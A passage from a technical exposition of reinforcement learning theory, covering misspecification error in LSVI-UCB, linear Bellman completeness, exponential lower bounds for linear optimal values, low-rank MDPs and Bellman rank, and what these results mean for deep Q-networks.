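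$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\alpha_i|\le\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi_i\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\le\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\sqrt{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi_i\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}^2}\le\sqrt{dn}\;\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}.$$

In episode k, the extra error is at most ζH√(dk) times the elliptical width, plus ζH. This bound holds for all V at once, so it needs no covering argument.

Random noise partly cancels when the learner averages it, so its contribution shrinks with the width. The misspecification error has an extra factor of √k that offsets this shrinking. When the data cover all directions, the width is about √(d/k), so √(dk) times the width stays near d for any k.

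The van example shows the same thing without an inequality. Suppose the linear model predicts averages of 8 and 5 at the two pairs in the data, but the true averages are 8.1 and 4.9, which ζ = 0.01 allows when H = 10. At (0, 1), the regression extrapolates with weights that approach −1/3 and 4/3 as data accumulate, so its estimate approaches 3.83, while the linear model predicts 4. A hundred times as much data cuts the standard deviation of the noise from about 0.5 to 0.05 but does not reduce the error of 0.17.

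To stay optimistic, the learner has to add the new error to its bonus. Jin and colleagues use

$$\beta_k=c\,\big(d\sqrt\iota+\zeta\sqrt{dk}\big)H,$$

which grows with k and requires the learner to know ζ. Even then the value estimates are optimistic only up to an error of 4H²ζ at the first step. Summing the extra bonuses with the potential lemma gives, up to logarithms,

$$\text{Regret}(K)\lesssim\sqrt{d^3H^3T}+\zeta dHT.$$

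The second term grows linearly in T. Dividing it by K = T/H shows that the average loss per episode may never fall below order ζdH². (As printed, the recursion lemma in the paper omits a term of 4Hζ that its proof contains. The omission adds only order ζHT to the regret, so the theorem stands.)

One factor of √d in this term is avoidable. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once to the whole sum gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\alpha_i|\le\sqrt{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i^2}\le\sqrt n\;\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}},$$

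because $\sum_i\alpha_i^2=\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}(\Lambda-\lambda I)\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ is at most the squared width. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, use a bound of this form for their algorithm ELEANOR, and it works equally well in the proof for LSVI-UCB. The table gives the resulting loss per episode for d = H = 10, where the largest possible loss is 10. The last two columns ignore constants and logarithms.

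| ζ | Bound if the learner knew the nearest linear model, 2H(H+1)ζ | Sharper bound, ζ√d H² | Bound of Jin and colleagues, ζdH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.1 |

With ζ = 0.01, the published bound allows a loss equal to the whole range of values. With ζ = 0.001, it allows a tenth of the range, and running more than about d/ζ² = 10⁷ episodes hardly improves the bound.

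The remaining √d is unavoidable in general. Zanette and colleagues show that even in a one-step problem with reward error ζ, every algorithm has regret of order at least √d·ζK on some instance. They note that these definitions of misspecification are adversarial, and they expect better performance on less pathological problems. The errors $e(s_i,a_i)$ in a real environment could line up with the regression weights, but there is no reason to expect them to.

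### Linear backups without linear transitions

Least-squares value iteration without a bonus only ever averages functions of the form $\max_a\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$. Its regressions are therefore well specified under a weaker condition than linear transitions. An MDP with linear rewards is linear Bellman complete if, for every θ for which $\phi^\top\theta$ is bounded, there is a vector θ′ with

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}\phi(s',a')^\top\theta\;\Big|\;s,a\Big]=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta'\qquad\text{for all }s,a.$$

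Zanette and colleagues study an approximate version of linear Bellman completeness. The inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$ is the largest distance, over all steps and all bounded linear functions, between a function's Bellman backup and the nearest linear function. Linear Bellman completeness is the case $\mathcal I=0$. A ζ-approximately linear MDP has $\mathcal I$ of at most about ζ(H + 1).

Every linear MDP is linear Bellman complete, but some linear Bellman complete MDPs are not linear. Suppose a state is a number x between −1 and 1, there is only one action, and φ = (1, x)/√2. From a negative x the agent always moves to 0, and from any other x it moves to −1 or +1 with equal probability. A linear function a + bx′ of the next state x′ has average a in both cases, so every backup is linear. But the probability of landing on 0 jumps from 1 to 0 as x crosses zero, so it is not linear in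 x and the MDP is not linear.

The exploration bonus breaks this structure. After 192 visits to 0 and three visits each to −1 and +1, with λ = 1, the elliptical width is 0.07 at 0 and 0.36 at ±1. The average bonus at the next state is then 0.07β when x is negative and 0.36β otherwise. This is a step function, and every linear fit to it has an error of at least 0.14β at some x. In a linear MDP the backup of any function is linear, even if the function includes the bonus, so LSVI-UCB can add its bonus state by state.

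Adding features can also break Bellman completeness. This happens in the example if φ gains a third coordinate proportional to x², because the value function x′² then becomes linear in the features, and its average over next states jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. A linear MDP stays linear when features are added, but d increases.

Jin and colleagues prove that the assumption of linear transitions cannot be weakened if backups must stay linear for every policy, as long as there are finitely many states and each has two actions with different features. To see why, fix a next state y with such actions a and b, and pick w so that $w^\top(\phi(y,a)-\phi(y,b))=1$. Take two policies that agree everywhere except at y, where one plays a and the other b. The backups of $\phi^\top w$ under the two policies differ by $P_h(y\mid\cdot)$. If both backups are linear, so is their difference, and repeating this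 for each y shows that all transition probabilities are linear.

This argument does not apply to linear Bellman completeness, because that condition concerns only the greedy policy of each linear function. Another weaker condition requires $Q^\pi$ to be linear for every policy π, but places no requirement on linear functions that are not the value of some policy. Zanette and colleagues give examples showing that this condition does not imply linear transitions, and that neither it nor Bellman completeness implies the other.

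### Which of these problems an efficient algorithm can solve

ELEANOR perturbs the regression coefficients instead of adding a bonus, so its value functions stay linear and its regret remains of order $dH^2\sqrt K$ under linear Bellman completeness. A positive inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$ adds a term of order $\sqrt d\,H\,\mathcal I K$ to the regret. The algorithm remains impractical because choosing the perturbations at all $H$ steps jointly is a nonconvex optimisation problem.

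Efficient algorithms exist for several special cases.

| Setting | Algorithm | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | LSVI-UCB | Known features |
| Bellman complete, some policy reaches every feature direction | FRANCIS | Reachability |
| Bellman complete, few actions | PSDP-UCB | Exponent grows with the number of actions |
| Bellman complete, deterministic transitions | Two algorithms, from 2024 and 2026 | Random rewards and starting states allowed |
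| Bellman complete, general | None as of July 2026 | – |

*Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) shows that some exploration bonuses have linear backups and uses them to construct the PSDP-UCB algorithm. The algorithm needs $(HdA/\varepsilon)^{O(A)}$ samples and time. If the constant in the exponent were 1, then for d = H = 10 and ε = 1 this would be 40,000 with two actions and 3 × 10¹³ with five. The proof also assumes that the coefficient vectors have bounded length, but under Bellman completeness their length can grow from step to step.

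For deterministic transitions, *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) gives an algorithm that works with many actions. The algorithm needs a subroutine that maximises a linear function of the features over all state-action pairs, which may be intractable. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, replace this subroutine with one that maximises only over the actions in a given state. LSVI-UCB also needs this maximisation, which is a simple loop over the actions when there are finitely many.

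The algorithm works forward through the steps. At each step, it looks for a policy whose features fall outside the subspace found so far and adds a direction when it finds one, so the search ends after at most d additions. The search is exact because transitions are deterministic and the learner sets the reward itself in this phase. The regression targets therefore contain no noise, and least squares returns the true backup at every pair whose features lie in the span of the data. The proof uses a counting argument to check that a sample spans the features that future episodes will encounter. Among n + 1 vectors in d dimensions, at most d lie outside the span of the others. If the vectors are independent draws from one distribution, the last therefore lies outside the span of the first n with probability at most d/(n + 1).

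In a second phase, the algorithm estimates the reward coefficients by ridge regression and plans with the estimated rewards. The reward's coefficient vector has length at most √d by assumption, so the length of the value functions' coefficient vectors does not matter.

"Efficient" here means polynomial, but the polynomials are large. Estimating the average features of a single policy takes on the order of $d^6H^8/\varepsilon^2$ episodes under the stated parameters, or $10^{14}$ for $d = H = 10$ and $\varepsilon$ near 1. ELEANOR's regret bound corresponds to about $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in total, or $10^6$ for the same values.

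The question was still open for random transitions and many actions when Mhammedi and colleagues revised their paper in July 2026. The alternative to bonuses is to build a small set of policies that together reach everything reachable. In other models, proofs for this method treat states that no policy reaches with much probability as if they ended the episode. This fails under Bellman completeness because changing what happens after some states can make the backups nonlinear.

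### When only the optimal values are linear

A still weaker assumption requires only that $Q_h^\star$ be linear in φ. Two lower bounds, each under different conditions, show that finding its d coefficients at each step can take exponentially many samples, even though a learner who knew them could act optimally.

The older result, by Du and co-authors, concerns values that are only approximately linear. An example is a binary tree of depth H where exactly one of the 2ᴴ state-action pairs at the last step gives a reward of 1 and all other rewards are 0. Any algorithm has to search for this pair, and a simulator hardly helps because each query rules out only one candidate.

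The features do not help either. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, k unit vectors with all pairwise inner products at most γ in absolute value exist in dimension 8 log(k)/γ². Each state-action pair in the tree can therefore have its own such vector as its features. At every step, $Q^\star$ is 1 at the pair on the winning path and 0 elsewhere. The linear function that uses that pair's vector as its coefficients matches $Q^\star$ up to an error of γ. For H = 50 and γ = 0.25, about 4,400 features are enough, while the tree has about 10¹⁵ final pairs. The values of every other policy are also linear up to γ, because they are also zero off the winning path.

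In d dimensions the lemma gives about $e^{d\gamma^2/8}$ vectors, which is exponential in d for a constant γ but not for γ near 1/√d. This matches the upper bounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) recalls that if the values of all policies are linear up to an error of ε, a learner with a simulator can find a policy with a loss of order √d·ε in polynomially many queries. A loss of order ε requires exponentially many.

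The tree does not contradict the theorem for nearly linear transitions, since its transitions are far from linear. Suppose a deterministic step can lead to N different next states, and pick one state-action pair for each. The transition probabilities of these pairs form the N × N identity matrix. Any matrix of rank d differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least N − d, so at some pair the squared error is at least 1 − d/N. The absolute errors at that pair add up to at least the square root of this, and total variation distance is at least half their sum:

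$$\zeta\ge\tfrac12\sqrt{1-d/N}.$$

If N is much larger than d, ζ is therefore close to or above 0.5. An error of γ in each value is a far milder condition than an error of ζ in each distribution.

Weisz and colleagues then proved that even if $Q^\star$ is exactly linear, any planner that always comes within 9/128 of the optimal value needs $\min(e^{\Omega(d)},\Omega(2^H))$ simulator queries in the worst case. This lower bound also applies to learners without a simulator.

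Weisz and colleagues again use a tree, but every state offers the same set of actions, exponentially many in d, with nearly orthogonal feature vectors. One hidden action is optimal everywhere. Taking it gives an immediate reward and ends the episode, while any other action leads one level deeper. A planner can look for the hidden action by trying all the actions in the first state, or by looking for clues in the random rewards at the last step, where the signal is exponentially small in H. The signal grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start, so the gap between the hidden action and the others in the first state is at least 1/4. The lengths of the feature vectors are chosen so that $Q^\star$ is exactly linear whichever action is the hidden one.

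| | Du and co-authors | Weisz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is linear | All policies' values, up to an error well above 1/√d | Optimal values, exactly |
| Actions per state | 2 | Exponentially many in d |
| Simulator | Does not help | Does not help |
| Transitions | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Rewards | Deterministic | Random at the last step |

The randomness in the last row is essential. If transitions and rewards are both deterministic and $Q^\star$ is exactly linear, a method by Wen and Van Roy acts suboptimally in at most d episodes.

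The exponential in d also stays small until d is large. With the inner products set to 1/4, the construction of Weisz and colleagues has about $e^{(d-1)/128}$ actions. This is about 2,450 actions for d = 1,000, where the lower bound is fewer than 200 queries, and about 10¹⁷ actions for d = 5,000. When the horizon H is short, least-squares value iteration with a simulator finds a policy with loss δ in about $H^5d^{H+1}/\delta^2$ queries, which is polynomial in d for any fixed H.

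Shariff and Szepesvári showed that, with a simulator, a polynomial number of queries suffices under linear $Q^\star$ if the features have polynomially many anchor pairs. Nearly orthogonal vectors do not meet this condition.

These bounds concern the number of samples needed, but computation is also an obstacle. Golowich and Moitra, citing earlier work, note that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy when the only assumption is that $Q^\star$ is linear, unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

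### Features that the learner must find itself

In a low-rank MDP the transitions factor as $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)=\langle\phi^\star(s,a),\mu_h(\cdot)\rangle$, as in a linear MDP, but the learner knows only a class of candidates for $\phi^\star$. The learner therefore can't use any of the bounds so far, because they start from the Gram matrix and the elliptical width, which both require $\phi^\star$. The past transitions that count as evidence for a new state-action pair can differ from one candidate to another.

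The low rank still helps. Jamieson, in *Lecture 15*, a set of slides from 2026, explains how through a quantity called Bellman rank. Let f and g be two candidate Q-functions. Run the greedy policy of f up to step h, then take the action that g prefers, and record how badly g violates the Bellman equation on average. For a low-rank MDP this average is

$$\mathcal E_h(f,g)=\Big\langle\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\big[\phi^\star(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})\big],\;\int b_g(s)\,d\mu_{h-1}(s)\Big\rangle,$$

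where $b_g(s)$ is the violation at state s. The formula holds because the distribution of the state at step h is linear in the average features one step earlier. Both vectors have d entries, so the table of all $\mathcal E_h(f,g)$ has rank at most d, however many candidates there are and whether or not anyone knows φ*.

The learner uses this to eliminate candidates. In each round, it runs the greedy policy of the remaining candidate f with the highest predicted value. This prediction exceeds the policy's actual value by exactly $\sum_h\mathcal E_h(f,f)$. If the gap is small, the policy is near-optimal, because the true $Q^\star$ is still among the candidates and its predicted value is no higher than f's. If the gap is large, the learner discards every candidate g whose violation on the collected data is clearly nonzero. Each round with a large gap reveals a new direction in a d-dimensional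 space, so about dH rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

When the features are unknown, the learner needs more samples for two reasons. First, the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate feature maps. This logarithm is about 14 for a million candidates, but about 22 million for a network with a million 32-bit parameters, if every setting counts as a candidate. Second, the number of samples grows with the number of actions A. The learner has to use the same batch of data for every g, so it takes a random action at step h, and only one in A of these matches a given g's action. LSVI-UCB avoids any dependence on A because it can use the known features to determine which actions are alike.

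Elimination over a large class is impractical. FLAMBE (Agarwal et al., 2020) instead alternates between exploring and fitting φ* and μ together by maximum likelihood. It assumes access to a subroutine that solves the fitting problem. It also needs a class of candidates for μ, because the transition distribution can't be learned in total variation distance without one. A later algorithm by Mhammedi et al. does not need that class. It looks for d policies such that the average features of any policy are a linear combination of theirs with bounded coefficients, and explores by running those policies.

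### Learned features and deep reinforcement learning

A deep Q-network's hidden layers compute features, and its last layer computes a linear function of them. The network trains on the same kind of targets as LSVI-UCB. Whether the theory applies to it depends on whether the learned features make the environment nearly linear.

Learned features often cannot make ζ small when the error is measured in total variation distance. Many games and simulators are deterministic, so the inequality above applies to them. If 512 features describe a step that can lead to a million different screens, ζ is at least 0.49 for any features a network could learn, and the regret guarantee for nearly linear transitions is vacuous. Environments that fit the model with a small d have transitions like the van's, where the next state comes from one of a few broad distributions.

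The proofs can still hold when the linear assumption fails, because they don't use all of it. Jin and colleagues point out that their proof only needs the average of V over next states to be linear in φ for the value functions V that the algorithm can produce. If these functions vary in only a few ways, a few hundred features may capture their averages well, even in a deterministic game with a huge number of states.

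That weaker property is also easier to test. Nobody can measure ζ over a large state space, because that would take about as many samples as learning the distribution itself. But in a deterministic environment, one can fit $V(s')$ on the features and measure the error on held-out transitions. With enough training data, the remaining error is misspecification. Benchmark scores don't measure misspecification. For example, the 2022 paper on contrastive representation learning reported strong results for features trained to fit a linear MDP, which shows that the training objective is useful but not how large ζ is.

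Researchers draw different conclusions from this. One view treats linear models as the simplest case of what practitioners already do. Golowich and Moitra note that value iteration with function approximation is decades old and still underlies many empirical methods, and Mhammedi and colleagues argue that the deterministic case is relevant to simulators, games and robots with known physics. On this view, the theory explains which conditions matter for both linear functions and neural networks. Regression on the learner's own value estimates is safe when the function class is closed under backups and can diverge when it is not.

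The opposing view is that the guarantees do not cover neural networks. The theorems for LSVI-UCB assume a feature map φ fixed before the first episode, while a network changes its features throughout training, which alters every past Gram matrix and invalidates a cover built for one feature map. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* raises a related problem with the theory of richer function classes, where most algorithms with guarantees require too much computation to run. Jin and colleagues themselves call linear transitions a requirement that "could be strong in practice".

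The negative results transfer to deep reinforcement learning better than the positive ones. A large network's ability to represent $Q^\star$ accurately does not by itself explain why it learns, because the lower bounds require exponentially many samples even when the representation is exact. Successful deep reinforcement learning must therefore benefit from some further property of its environments, such as nearly closed backups, near-determinism or a large gap between actions. The regret bounds do not identify which, and the held-out regression test would check only for nearly closed backups.
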